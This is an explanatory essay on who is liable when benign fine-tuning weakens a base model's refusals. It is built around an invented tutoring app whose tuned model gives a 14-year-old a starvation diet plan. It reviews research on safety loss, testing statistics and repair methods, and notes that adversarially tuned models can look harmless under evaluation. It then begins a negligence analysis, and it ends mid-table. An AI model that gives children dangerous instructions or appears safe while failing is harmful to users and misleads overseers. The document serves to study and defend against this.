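# Who is responsible when fine-tuning removes an AI model's safety behaviour

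## A tutoring app built on another company's model

Many companies build AI products by adapting a *base model* (also called a foundation model), a general AI model that another company trained to handle a wide range of tasks. One common way to adapt it is *fine-tuning*, which means training it further on a smaller dataset. This changes the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output. The company that trained the base model, here called the *base developer*, usually also trained it to refuse or redirect harmful requests. Fine-tuning can weaken this *safety behaviour*, even when the company doing it means no harm and uses harmless data. If someone is hurt as a result, at least two companies contributed to the harm, and it is not obvious which of them should be held responsible.

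### The case

In this invented example, a company sells a tutoring app to schools in the United States and the European Union. It starts from a base model with 8 billion parameters (or weights), which is small by current standards, and fine-tunes it on 50 million tokens of tutoring dialogue. A token is a word or part of one, so this is very roughly 40 million words. The dialogues are good, patient explanations of fractions, photosynthesis and the causes of the First World War, and contain nothing harmful. The company checks that the tuned model teaches better than the original, but assumes without checking that it still refuses harmful requests.

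Schools with a total of 20,000 pupils buy the app. Each pupil has about 100 chats with it a year, or 2 million chats in all, so one dangerous answer in every 100,000 chats would mean twenty a year. One evening a 14-year-old who is using the app for biology homework asks how to lose weight fast by barely eating. The base model would have declined and suggested talking to a parent or a doctor. The tuned model lays out a plan, and the pupil follows it and ends up in hospital.

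The app is an ordinary kind of product. Khan Academy, an education non-profit, fine-tuned a small Microsoft model called Phi-3. Microsoft's *Announcing fine-tuning for customization and support for new models in Azure AI* reports that this version found and fixed pupils' maths mistakes better than other models did. The example is comparable to the app, but not to the injury.

### Where the question comes from

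The case comes from two short passages in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two leading models of the time, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2, and found that both carried out more harmful requests afterwards, even when the training data was harmless and widely used. They then described a hypothetical educational chatbot for high-school students whose maker trusts the original safety training too much and takes no precautions of its own. The chatbot's safety degrades "inadvertently and silently", and it produces harmful content far outside its educational purpose.

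Near the end of the paper, Qi and colleagues returned to the example, now a tutoring app for K-12 pupils (kindergarten to the last year of school), and discussed legal liability. They doubted that anyone was clearly liable under the law of 2023 if a fine-tuning party removed the safety mechanisms a model's creator had built in, by accident or on purpose, and the model then did damage. They added that the fine-tuning might break the causal link to the base developer, provided that the original model could not have served the harmful purpose without it. They were much firmer in their practical advice that the education company "must make the same safety investment as the original model".

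The proviso about the original model fits the pupil's plain question, which the base model would have refused. It fits less well if a determined teenager could have tricked the base model into giving the same answer. "The same safety investment" is also hard to take literally. According to the paper, base developers use thousands or millions of examples for safety training, and a small company buys access to a base model largely because it cannot afford training on that scale. A duty to test the tuned model's refusals and repair any that fail is easier to defend.

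Henderson, Qi and colleagues (2024) presented the K-12 example to lawmakers in *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning*, a policy brief for Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. In this version, the customer "did not realize that the tuning process also removed safety measures", and the brief's first recommendation was to warn customers.

### What fine-tuning touches and what it leaves alone

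The training procedure fits on one line, in the notation of Qi and colleagues. The dataset has *m* examples. Each consists of a system prompt *s* (standing instructions, such as "you are a patient tutor"), a user's message *u*, and the answer *a* that the company would like to see. Write θ for the base model's weights and Δθ for the change to them. Training searches for the change that makes the wanted answers as probable as possible:

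$$\min_{\Delta\theta}\; \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p\,(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta)$$

The fine-tuning loss is a sum over the tutoring examples only. If no pupil in the dataset asks for anything dangerous, no term in the sum directly penalises the model for losing a refusal. The base developer also trained the refusals into the model, partly on written examples of good answers (instruction tuning) and partly by using people's judgements of answers to steer it (reinforcement learning from human feedback), so they are stored in the same weights as its knowledge of fractions. Fine-tuning can therefore change the refusals as a side effect, even while every metric the app company tracks improves.

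A filter is a separate program that screens what goes into the model and what comes out. Fine-tuning leaves it intact because it is not part of the model's weights. Microsoft places default filters around the OpenAI models on its cloud service. When a prompt or an answer exceeds a severity threshold in a category such as violence or self-harm, the filter blocks it and returns an error. But Microsoft's customers can reconfigure all of these filters, and a company that runs a model on its own servers has a filter only if it installs one. If there was a filter in the invented case, it let the diet plan through.

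### Hosted fine-tuning and open weights

The app company could have fine-tuned the model in either of two ways, and the choice affects who had a chance to notice the problem.

In *hosted fine-tuning*, the training runs on servers belonging to the base developer or a cloud company. OpenAI's customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, describes the steps. The customer uploads a file of at least ten example conversations (OpenAI suggests starting with 50). OpenAI updates the weights and returns an identifier that the customer's software uses to call the new model. The customer never holds the weights and may have little control over the training. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo this way, the only setting they could change was the number of passes over the data.

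A host can test a fine-tuned model before anyone uses it. OpenAI evaluates each one in 13 categories of harm and blocks it if too many answers in a category fail. One category covers encouragement of eating disorders, which would be the right test for the pupil's question. But a model that fails only occasionally can still pass, and OpenAI tells customers to run their own evaluations as well.

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes two checks for fine-tuned versions of GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Microsoft screens the customer's data before training, then simulates conversations with the tuned model before release. Clean tutoring dialogues should pass the data screen easily, so detecting any loss of safety behaviour would depend on the simulated conversations. Microsoft keeps only the final verdict, "deployable or not deployable", so a court could not later learn from that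 record how narrowly the model had passed.

Some technical researchers conclude that the host is responsible. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025), for example, places the onus of ensuring safety "squarely on the service provider", because the host both trains the model and delivers its answers. This is a reasonable description of who can act, but as a claim about the law it is only an assumption, made to set up an engineering problem.

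Hosted fine-tuning is also becoming harder to get from OpenAI, the best-known supplier. OpenAI closed its self-serve service to organisations that had never used it on 7 May 2026, and will stop accepting new training jobs from existing customers on 6 January 2027. Models already tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. Microsoft was still recommending fine-tuning to businesses in February, in its post *Beyond the Prompt* (2026). A tutoring start-up that began work in December 2026 would have to use another host or open weights.

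An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download and change. The app company trains it on machines that it owns or rents, so no host screens the data, tests the result or blocks the release, and the base developer cannot take the model back. The app company could also start from a model whose safety behaviour someone else has already weakened. Public model hubs offer versions that third parties have fine-tuned, and *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) points out that organisations may reuse these without repeating the original safety training. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) advises developers to test safety again after any fine-tuning, however minor it seems, but no host or base developer will do this if the app company does not.

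Henderson and colleagues warned against overstating the difference between closed and open models, because fine-tuning access makes a closed model nearly as risky as an open one. Their experiments support this claim about risk. But the difference still matters for responsibility, because a company hosting the model had an opportunity to catch the fault that a publisher of downloadable weights did not have.

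### Who controls what, and who can see it

Five parties stand between the original training and the hospital. The table shows the usual position; contracts can change it.

| Party | Controls | Can see | Usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base developer | Original safety training, licence terms, documentation | Known weaknesses of the base model | The tutoring data and the chats, unless it is also the host |
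| Host (if there is one) | The training run, tests before release, access to the model | The training data and the test results | How schools use the app |
| App company | Choice of model, training data, its own tests, design of the app | The dialogues, its test results, complaints | How the base developer built the refusals |
| School | Whether to buy, which pupils use it, supervision | Pupils' use in class, complaints | Whether the refusals survived |
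| Child and parents | What the child types, whether the child uses the app at home | The answers on the screen | Almost everything behind them |

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern more generally. Developers know how their models tend to fail but not how others will use them. The firms that adapt the models are often smaller and less technically capable, yet they do the customising in the settings where harm occurs. Users understand their own purposes best but may not know about faults that developers or adapting firms have already found. Commercial secrecy is one reason this knowledge is not shared. A firm may also not realise it has created a risk, or the risk may appear only when two firms' contributions are combined, as in the tutoring case, where neither the base model nor the dialogues were dangerous separately.

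*AI Supply Chains* (2025) notes that a downstream developer, here the app company, cannot probe an upstream model as it would one built in-house. The base developer may likewise see little of how the app is used. For one type of deployment on its cloud, Microsoft does not share prompts and outputs with the company that made the model, so a base developer whose model ran there would not learn of the pupil's question from Microsoft.

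AI toys offer some evidence of how this works in practice, though the case involved access to a model, not fine-tuning. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), a report for the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund, found that AI toys can have disturbing conversations. According to OPB's *Consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025), OpenAI suspended FoloToy, the maker of a talking teddy bear, after PIRG reported that the bear gave details on how to find and light matches. A company that serves a model over the internet can therefore cut a customer off, which the publisher of open weights cannot do, but OpenAI acted after outsiders had tested the toy. Futurism later reported that FoloToy still claimed to offer OpenAI's models while OpenAI maintained that the ban stood, and PIRG could not establish which was true.

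An injured family would have the same difficulty. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used more than 13,000 public documents to trace links among about 9,700 organisations, but they stress that such documents omit private deals. The parents may need a lawsuit to find out which base model the app uses.

### The trouble with the word "deployer"

Writers on this subject often say that "the deployer" should be responsible, but they mean different companies. Reed and colleagues mean the firm that adapts a model for a particular use, here the app company. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) seems to mean the same firm when it lists product liability for "deployers of modified models". Henderson and colleagues use "model deployers" for the companies that offer models to customers and could impose licence terms on them.

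The EU's AI Act uses the word in another way. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a *provider* as a person or organisation that develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A *deployer* uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. The app company sells a tutoring system under its own brand, so it is normally the provider of that system, and the school is the deployer. Whether the app company also becomes the provider of a new *general-purpose AI model*, the Act's term for a base model, is a separate and harder question. The names "app company" and "school" avoid confusion between these meanings.

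### Four routes to responsibility

The family's most familiar route is *negligence*, which is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. The dispute would be over whether the app company should have tested the refusals before selling to schools, and whether the base developer or the host should have tested or warned.

*Product liability* can require a manufacturer to pay for harm caused by a defect without proof of carelessness, which lawyers call strict liability. The supplier of a component, in this case the company that supplied the base model, may also be liable.

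Under *regulation*, authorities can demand tests, documents and incident reports, and can penalise a company that fails to supply them even if its app never harms a pupil. Examples include the AI Act and special rules for services that children use.

*Contract* law governs the promises the companies and the school have made to one another. Contracts can require the app company to test the tuned model, or limit what the base developer owes if the model fails. They also affect *recourse*, the right of a company that has compensated the family to recover some or all of the money from another company that shares the blame.

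## How ordinary fine-tuning weakens safety behaviour, and how to test for it

Whichever route the family takes, two factual questions will come up early: whether the tutoring company could have expected its harmless dialogues to weaken the model's refusals, and whether a test would have shown that they had. Researchers have measured this effect since 2023. Harmless fine-tuning often weakens refusals, sometimes badly, but in several experiments it did little or no damage. It is hard to tell from the training data alone which result to expect, so the company has to test the tuned model.

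### Why training on good answers can erode refusals

The fine-tuning loss in the previous section has one term for each example. That term is itself a sum, because a language model writes its answer one token at a time:

$$-\log p(a \mid s,u;\theta) \;=\; \sum_{t=1}^{|a|} -\log p(a_t \mid s,u,a_{<t};\theta)$$

Here $a_t$ is the token at position *t* of the wanted answer, and $a_{<t}$ is everything before it. A wanted token adds about 0.1 to the loss if the model gives it a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if the probability is 0.01. Training lowers the total by changing the weights in many small steps. The *learning rate* sets the size of the steps, and the tokens to which the model gave the lowest probabilities tend to cause the largest changes.

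Nearly every answer in the tutoring data opens helpfully, with words such as "Good question, let's take this step by step". Training on these answers makes such openings more probable. Because the model uses the same weights for every request, they can also become more probable after a question about starving oneself.

One explanation for the damage is catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose older skills they no longer practise when they train on new material. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) took two sets of harmless questions, replaced the human-written answers with the model's own, and fine-tuned the model on those. The model had almost nothing new to learn, and it lost far less of its safety behaviour than when the same procedure used the human-written answers. New content therefore seems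 to cause most of the damage, which is a problem for companies that fine-tune a model to teach it something new.

Another explanation is the tension between helpfulness and harmlessness. A model that refuses everything is harmless but useless, so the base developer has to balance the two, and training data made up only of helpful answers can upset that balance. A result in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026) fits this explanation well. Meta's Llama-3-8B originally refused 72% of a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous. After three rounds of ordinary fine-tuning, it refused about 12% of them, but it also carried out many more harmful requests. A tutoring company that noticed only the drop in needless refusals would count this as an improvement.

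In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue that safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens (words or parts of words) of an answer. When they gave Llama-2-7B-Chat harmful requests, 96% of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The version of Llama-2 from before safety training carried out 69% of the same requests, but only 2% when they forced its answers to start with "I apologize, but I cannot". Once an answer opens with a refusal, the rest tends to follow, so safety training can succeed by changing little more than the opening. Fine-tuning that changes how answers begin could then undo most of its effect. When they fine-tuned on harmful examples, they found the largest changes in the first few tokens. They consider the same mechanism likely for harmless data but have not shown it directly.

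*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists other possible explanations, including that safety behaviour depends on a small set of weights, and that models tend to revert towards what they learned in their much larger original training. Several of these explanations may be true at once. Under any of them, fine-tuning could weaken a model's refusals even when none of the training examples is harmful.

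### The 2023 experiments

Qi and colleagues published the first widely cited measurements. They wrote 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibited. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5, where 5 meant that the model had fully carried out the request. The *harmfulness rate* is the share of answers that scored 5. The researchers tested each model, fine-tuned it with a single pass over a harmless dataset, and tested it again with the same system prompt.

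The text datasets were Alpaca and Dolly, two popular collections of everyday instructions with good answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% after fine-tuning on Alpaca (from 18 of the 330 requests to 105), and from 4.5% to 23.9% after Dolly. Llama-2-7b-Chat's rate rose from 0.3% (a single request) to 16.1% after Alpaca. Training it on conversations about images raised the rate from zero to 18.8%.

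These models are now old and the exact figures are out of date, but two findings still matter for the tutoring company. Larger learning rates and smaller batches (fewer examples per training step) generally made the loss of safety behaviour worse. Refusals also weakened more consistently for requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for requests in other categories. An average over 11 categories is therefore a poor guide to how the model would answer a teenager's question about dieting.

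Someone who tries to remove a model's refusals can remove them much more thoroughly than ordinary fine-tuning does, and *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) warns that the resulting model may still look harmless under evaluation.

### Newer models and school subjects

Since then researchers have tried newer models, longer training and data closer to a tutor's. Each team uses its own harmful requests and judge, so the rates below can be compared before and after tuning within one experiment, but not between experiments.

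Ruellan and Benavides-Prado studied repeated fine-tuning of the same model, which a tutoring company might do each time it adds a subject. They trained models on three harmless tasks in a row: writing code, summarising German news and answering science questions. Averaged over all six possible task orders, the share of 240 harmful requests that Llama-3-8B carried out rose from 5.8% to 33.5%. Gemma-2-9B's share rose less, from 2.1% to 8.5%, and Mistral-7B's rose from 52.1% to 68.7%. Before any fine-tuning, Mistral-7B carried out more of the harmful requests than Llama-3-8B did after all three rounds, so the choice of base model can matter more than the fine-tuning a company does afterwards.

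The order of the tasks made a large difference. Science questions raised Llama's rate to only 10.4% when they came first, but the final rate averaged 47.7% when they came last. A company that found a small loss of safety behaviour after the first round could not assume that the next round would also cause a small loss.

*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study to the tutoring case. They fine-tuned four small open models on several tasks, including about 7,500 primary-school maths problems with worked solutions and 8,500 science questions with reasoning. In each case they picked the version that scored best on the subject, as a real company probably would, and gave it 1,840 harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of answers that Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, labelled harmful.

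| Model | Before tuning | After maths | After science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.4% | 11.2% | 10.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1% | 6.9% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.0% | 8.5% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.8% | 7.0% | 5.7% |

Most of these changes are small, and half are improvements. The 8-billion-parameter Llama, the same size as the tutoring company's model, became slightly worse after fine-tuning on maths and slightly better after science. This is the best evidence the company could offer that it had no reason to expect trouble. It also agrees fairly well with the modest rise that Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured when science questions came first.

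This does not settle the matter in the company's favour. The science set has about 10 million tokens, a fifth the size of the tutoring data, and neither set contains anything like a long, friendly conversation with a child. The direction of the change also depended on the test. After maths training, Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than the original on one public set of harmful requests and less safe on another.

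Evidence from published models is also mixed. *Safety Direction Adapter* audited versions of two small open models that other people had fine-tuned and released. On a 100-point safety scale, eight Llama derivatives scored on average 4.9 points below Meta's own instruction-tuned version, while four Qwen derivatives scored 0.7 points above Qwen's. The sample was not random, since it favoured well-documented models and included some whose makers had deliberately weakened the refusals. One of the eight Llama models is the version from before Meta's instruction training, and excluding it reduces the average loss to about 3 points.

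Individual models also varied widely around the averages. One Qwen model tuned for coding scored 13 points lower on safety. Another, tuned to operate software tools, scored 18 points higher but also refused far more harmless requests. The makers' published descriptions were a poor guide to what safety behaviour each model had lost.

### What makes the loss larger

How much safety behaviour a model loses depends on both the starting model and the training settings. *DataRx* (2026) found that Mistral, which had the weakest safety behaviour to begin with, lost a good deal more than the other models even at a low learning rate. In the same experiments, higher learning rates usually produced better scores on the task itself. A company that tunes its settings only for teaching quality may therefore choose ones that weaken refusals more.

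Fine-tuning may also weaken safety behaviour more when the tuning data resembles the base developer's safety data. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) built their own safety training for Llama-2, choosing examples that were either very similar or very dissimilar to the later tuning data. With 5,000 safety examples, the harmfulness rate after fine-tuning on Alpaca was 44.7% when the safety examples were similar and 39.7% when they were dissimilar. When they also mixed safety examples into the fine-tuning, the rates were 27.7% and 17.3%, a wider gap of about 10 points. They suggest that refusals learned from a narrow range of examples break down when later training covers the same range.

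The pattern did not hold with only 1,000 safety examples, when a random selection did worse than the similar one. The tutoring company could not use the finding anyway, because base developers seldom publish their safety data. A base developer or a host could measure the resemblance and warn the customer.

In their review of earlier work, Fraser and colleagues cite a finding that harmless training examples tend to weaken safety behaviour the most when they contain lists, bullet points or mathematical notation. Tutors' answers often contain all three.

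The same review describes a stranger effect called *emergent misalignment*. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model to write insecure code and found that it then behaved badly on a range of unrelated questions. This is probably not what happened to the pupil, because the tutoring dialogues are good. It would be relevant if the data contained a consistent, unnoticed fault, such as confident but dangerous health advice in the biology lessons.

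If the app uses voice, the company also needs to check how fine-tuning on audio affects safety. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on harmless recordings raised the success rate of harmful requests from single digits to as much as 87%. The researchers reached that worst case by selecting the recordings closest to harmful content.

Nearly all of these results concern small open models, like the one the tutoring company uses, so they are weaker evidence about large commercial models. OpenAI's guide lists three versions of GPT-4.1 for supervised fine-tuning, which date from April 2025.

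### Testing before and after

Testing should begin with the base model, before any fine-tuning. The company runs its test requests on that model with the same system prompt, settings and filters that the app will use, and saves the answers. Without this baseline, it cannot tell whether fine-tuning caused a bad answer or the base model already had the fault, which matters in any dispute with the base model's developer.

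After tuning, the company repeats the test on the exact weights it plans to release. Testing a model from an earlier training run on the same data is not a good substitute. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned models five times each, changing only the random seed, which sets the order of the examples and other chance details. In the most extreme case, the model carried out 73% of harmful requests with one seed and 82% with another. Even a single model scored differently across repeated tests, because models normally choose their words with some randomness. The company should therefore ask each question several times, using the same randomness setting as the app will.

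Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) point out in *Beyond Average Safety* that average safety scores can hide rare but severe failures. They propose limiting the share of test examples on which the model gets worse by more than a set amount. The company can apply this idea without the mathematics by comparing the old and new answers to each question. This could reveal, for example, that a model has become better at refusing to help with fraud but worse at refusing to help with starvation diets, even if its average score is unchanged.

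Whoever tests the model also has to decide what counts as a good answer. Some tests accept only a refusal, while others accept any answer that does no harm. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that the two approaches sometimes gave opposite results for the same model. For a child, a flat refusal is often a poor answer. A pupil who asks how to stop eating needs a kind reply that gives no plan and suggests talking to a parent, a school nurse or a doctor.

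Automated judges reduce the work of grading, but they make mistakes. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on multiple-choice science questions, its apparent harmfulness rose from 27% to 49%. The model had started answering nearly every prompt with a single letter, and the judge had marked many of those meaningless replies as unsafe. It would be worse for pupils if a judge passed a dangerous answer that sounds caring. People should read every answer the judge marks as unsafe and a good sample of those it marks as safe.

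Public test sets are a reasonable start, but most of their requests come from an adult world of malware, fraud and weapons. The tutoring company needs requests that its own pupils might make, in their spelling and slang, in every language the app supports, and sometimes several turns into a homework conversation. It also needs harmless questions on the same subjects, because a biology tutor that will not discuss digestion is no use. A first draft might look like this:

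| Subject | Request the app should redirect | Similar question it should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Eating | A plan for losing weight fast by barely eating | How the body uses stored fat |
| Self-harm | How to hide injuries from a parent | Why Romeo and Juliet kill themselves |
| Contact with strangers | How to keep an online adult "friend" secret | What consent means, for a health class |
| Alcohol and nicotine | How to buy vapes while under age | What nicotine does to the brain |
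| Home experiments | How to make a toxic gas for a prank | Why labels warn against mixing cleaners |

Teachers, school counsellors and paediatricians would write better prompts than engineers, and would be better at judging the answers.

### How many tests are enough

Suppose the tuned model fails on an unknown share *p* of the risky questions that pupils ask. The chance that it passes *n* independent tests without a single failure is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence, set that chance equal to 5%:

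$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a model passes 300 tests without a failure, the upper 95% confidence limit on its failure rate is about 1%, compared with about 10% for 30 tests. A small test can easily miss a serious problem. A model that fails on one in twenty risky questions has a 21% chance of passing all 30 tests.

Suppose one in a thousand of the app's 2 million chats a year contains a risky question. That rate is invented, but it isn't unreasonably high for teenagers. The app would then have 2,000 risky chats a year. After 300 clean tests, the company still could not rule out 20 dangerous answers a year. After 30, it could not rule out about 190. It would need about 6,000 clean tests to lower the limit to one a year.

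The arithmetic also applies to each subject separately. If the company spreads 300 tests evenly over the five subjects in the table, it has 60 on eating, and 60 clean results support only an upper limit of about 5% on the failure rate there. For a 1% limit in every subject, it needs 300 tests in each, or 1,500 in total. A computer can run those in an afternoon, and one person could read all the answers in 25 hours at a minute each. Those times are relevant when a court asks how much effort reasonable care would have required.

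The test is still useful if the model fails one of the 300 questions, but the limit rises to about 1.6%. After fixing that answer, the company must retest the model with new questions rather than rerun the same 300 and report no failures, because the fix has in effect tuned the model to the old ones.

All of this assumes that the tests are independent and representative. Ten rewordings of one question about dieting provide much less evidence than ten different questions. If pupils write in Polish and the tests are in English, the calculation doesn't apply to the Polish chats. The bound also depends on the judge's accuracy. If the judge misses one dangerous answer in five, a clean result on 300 tests puts the upper bound on the rate at about 1.25%.

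### What the hosts check

A company that uses hosted fine-tuning gets some of this testing from its supplier. OpenAI runs safety checks on all fine-tuned models, according to its *Safety checks* page. If Microsoft finds harmful material above a set severity in the training data, the fine-tuning job fails and the customer gets a message naming the type of harm, such as violence or self-harm.

A host's tests might well have caught the diet plan. But a host that passes any model below a fixed failure limit does not tell the customer how much the tuning has changed the model. A model could go from almost no failures to just under the limit and still pass. The host also may not know that the users will be 14.

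The checks can also change without the customer doing anything. In a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer described training GPT-4.1 mini on a dataset that had passed before, using the same seed and settings, only for the resulting model to fail. The dataset was harmless material about plans for analysing data. Someone replied that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this from happening again. This is a single complaint, but it is a reason for customers to keep their own test results and not rely on a supplier's verdict.

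With open weights, no host is involved. *SafeTune* (2026), a free software library for measuring and repairing lost safety behaviour, is meant for the company that did the fine-tuning, "the party best positioned to measure and repair the resulting drift". *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* gave that job to the service provider, but the two positions are compatible because that paper is about hosted training. The *SafeTune* licence allows audits but prohibits commercial exploitation, so a business would have to read it carefully before building the library into its release process.

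### Repair and its limits

If the company tests the model and finds that its refusals have weakened, the simplest remedy is to retrain from the base model with a lower learning rate, though this may reduce teaching quality. Making fewer passes over the data is less reliable. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that safety generally fell during the first two passes and then recovered, whereas in experiments by Fraser and colleagues, harmfulness stayed high or kept rising.

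The company can also mix safety examples, meaning harmful requests paired with refusals, into the tutoring data. Qi and colleagues tried this with GPT-3.5 Turbo and Alpaca. Adding 250 safety examples lowered the harmfulness rate from 31.8% to 21.8%, and adding 500 lowered it to 19.7%. Adding 1,000 did no better, at 22.1%. The lowest rate was still more than three times the original model's 5.5%. The researchers had expected a gap because OpenAI had trained the original model with human feedback as well as written examples, and a few hundred refusals cannot replace that training.

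Later work has found the method unreliable. *DataRx* reports that adding safety examples at random gives highly inconsistent results, and that choosing difficult examples works better. *AsFT* (2025) reports that two such methods work well only within a narrow range of learning rates. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) notes that good safety examples are expensive to collect, and that too many of them make a model reject harmless questions.

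Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured that last problem. In each of the three training rounds, they mixed 500 safety examples with 5,000 ordinary ones, and they tested two ways of using the safety examples. In the first, the model learned to reproduce the written answers, which included both refusals and helpful replies to harmless requests. In the second, called distillation, it learned to keep its word probabilities close to the original model's on the same examples. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B, averaged over three task orders. The last two columns come from separate sets of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

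| Training | Harmful requests carried out | Harmless refused (XSTest) | Harmless refused (OR-Bench hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 5.8% | 4.8% | 72.4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 38.3% | 3.5% | 11.1% |
| With written answers | 1.2% | 24.9% | 77.2% |
| With distillation | 4.9% | 4.5% | 74.9% |
| With both | 1.4% | 10.5% | 72.3% |

Written answers made the model safer than the original but much more likely to refuse harmless questions. Distillation almost restored the original's behaviour, so the result was only about as safe as the original. Mistral's original model was unsafe, and after distillation it still carried out 47% of harmful requests. Scores on the three training tasks were about the same whichever method the researchers used, so a company that checked only those scores would have missed both the loss of safety and the side effects of the repair.

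Other methods correct the weights after fine-tuning. SafeLoRA compares the changes that fine-tuning made with the direction in which the original safety training had moved the model, and adjusts the changes that fit poorly. Vishnubhotla and colleagues applied it to Llama-3.1-8B after maths training. The safest setting gave harmful answers to 2.5% of requests, half the original rate, but maths accuracy fell from 68% to 50%, close to the untuned model's 46%. A milder setting kept nearly all the accuracy, with a harmful rate of 3.2%. In the science experiment, however, the setting that kept the most accuracy was both less accurate and less safe than ordinary fine-tuning, with a harmful rate of 6.7% against 3.6%.

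*Safety Direction Adapter* presents a patch, a small change to the weights that someone can compute once from the original model and then add to any version derived from it. Across the Llama derivatives, the patch raised safety by about 8.5 points, more than fine-tuning had lowered it. It also raised safety on the Qwen models, but it reduced general ability and increased needless refusals more than it did on Llama.

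Base developers could make some of this less necessary. Qi, Panda and colleagues trained a model on answers that start out harmful and then turn into a refusal. Its safety behaviour then depended less on the opening words of an answer, which made the model harder to trick. They also designed a form of fine-tuning that keeps the first tokens of an answer from changing much. A customer can use such a method on open weights, but on a hosted service the host would have to offer it.

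An outside filter is the remaining safeguard, but filters vary widely in quality. In 2023 Qi and colleagues ran 100 plainly harmful answers through three standard moderation tools, which flagged between 17% and 27% of them, while GPT-4 with detailed instructions flagged all 100. A starvation diet is harder to catch than most of those answers, because it can read like ordinary nutrition advice unless the filter also has the pupil's question and age. The company should test the tuned model with the filter both on and off. If the model often fails without the filter, every pupil's safety depends on the filter catching each failure, and a later change to the filter's settings could expose all the pupils at once.

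## Negligence: who failed to take reasonable care

A test would probably have shown the tutoring company if its model had become much less safe. Negligence law determines whether the company had to run one. The pupil's family must prove four things against each defendant: that it owed the pupil a *duty* of care, that it failed to take reasonable care (*breach*), that this failure *caused* the injury, and that the injury is a kind of *damage* for which courts award money. In the United States, most of this is state law, so the details vary by state. Damage is easy to prove here because the pupil's hospital stay involved bodily injury. Many courts would require more if the pupil had only been frightened.

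### The app company's duty

A company that sells a product ordinarily owes reasonable care to the people the product could physically injure, whether or not they bought it. The landmark US case is *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), whose facts resemble the tutoring case. A car's owner was injured when one of its wooden wheels collapsed. Buick had bought the wheel from another manufacturer, but New York's highest court held that Buick could still be liable because a reasonable inspection would have revealed the defect. The tutoring company also sells a finished product with a major part from another supplier, and it altered that part first.

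Usually only the general kind of harm has to be foreseeable, and here it was, although the company will probably reply that nobody could have predicted this answer to this pupil. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) recounts how a 10-year-old asked Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, for a challenge and it suggested touching a coin to a half-inserted plug. The paper also notes that an early version of GPT-4 readily answered when OpenAI's testers asked how to self-harm without others noticing. Children do ask machines dangerous questions, and since 2023 published research has shown that harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals.

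Courts judge a business by what a reasonable company in the same trade would know, so a small company could be found negligent even if it never read the research. OpenAI also tells fine-tuning customers in its guide to run their own evaluations. The company would not have a complete defence just because rival tutoring companies skip the test too. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held tug owners responsible for going to sea without working radios, although few tug companies supplied them at the time.

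### What reasonable care would have cost

Hand also wrote the best-known formula for reasonable care, in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about an unattended barge that broke loose. Failing to take a precaution is careless if its burden *B* is smaller than the probability of harm *P* multiplied by the size of the loss *L*:

$$B < P \times L$$

To apply it to the tutoring company, suppose that 200 of the app's 2 million chats a year ask for something that could physically injure a pupil. This is a tenth of the 2,000 risky chats in the earlier testing example, which included less serious requests. Suppose also that fine-tuning raised the share of such requests the model carries out from 5.5% to 31.8%, as it did for GPT-3.5 Turbo in the experiments by Qi and colleagues. The number of extra harmful answers a year is then

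$$200 \times (0.318 - 0.055) = 52.6$$

If one harmful answer in 100 leads to an injury, and an average injury costs $200,000, the expected loss from each harmful answer is $2,000. The extra harm then comes to about $105,000 a year. If a thorough test costs $15,000, including fees for a paediatrician and a school counsellor to help write the questions, then on these figures skipping it was careless.

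All of these figures are invented except the two percentages, and those come from an old model and from adult requests about things like malware and fraud. The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the assumptions | Harmful answers avoided a year | Loss avoided | More than $15,000? |
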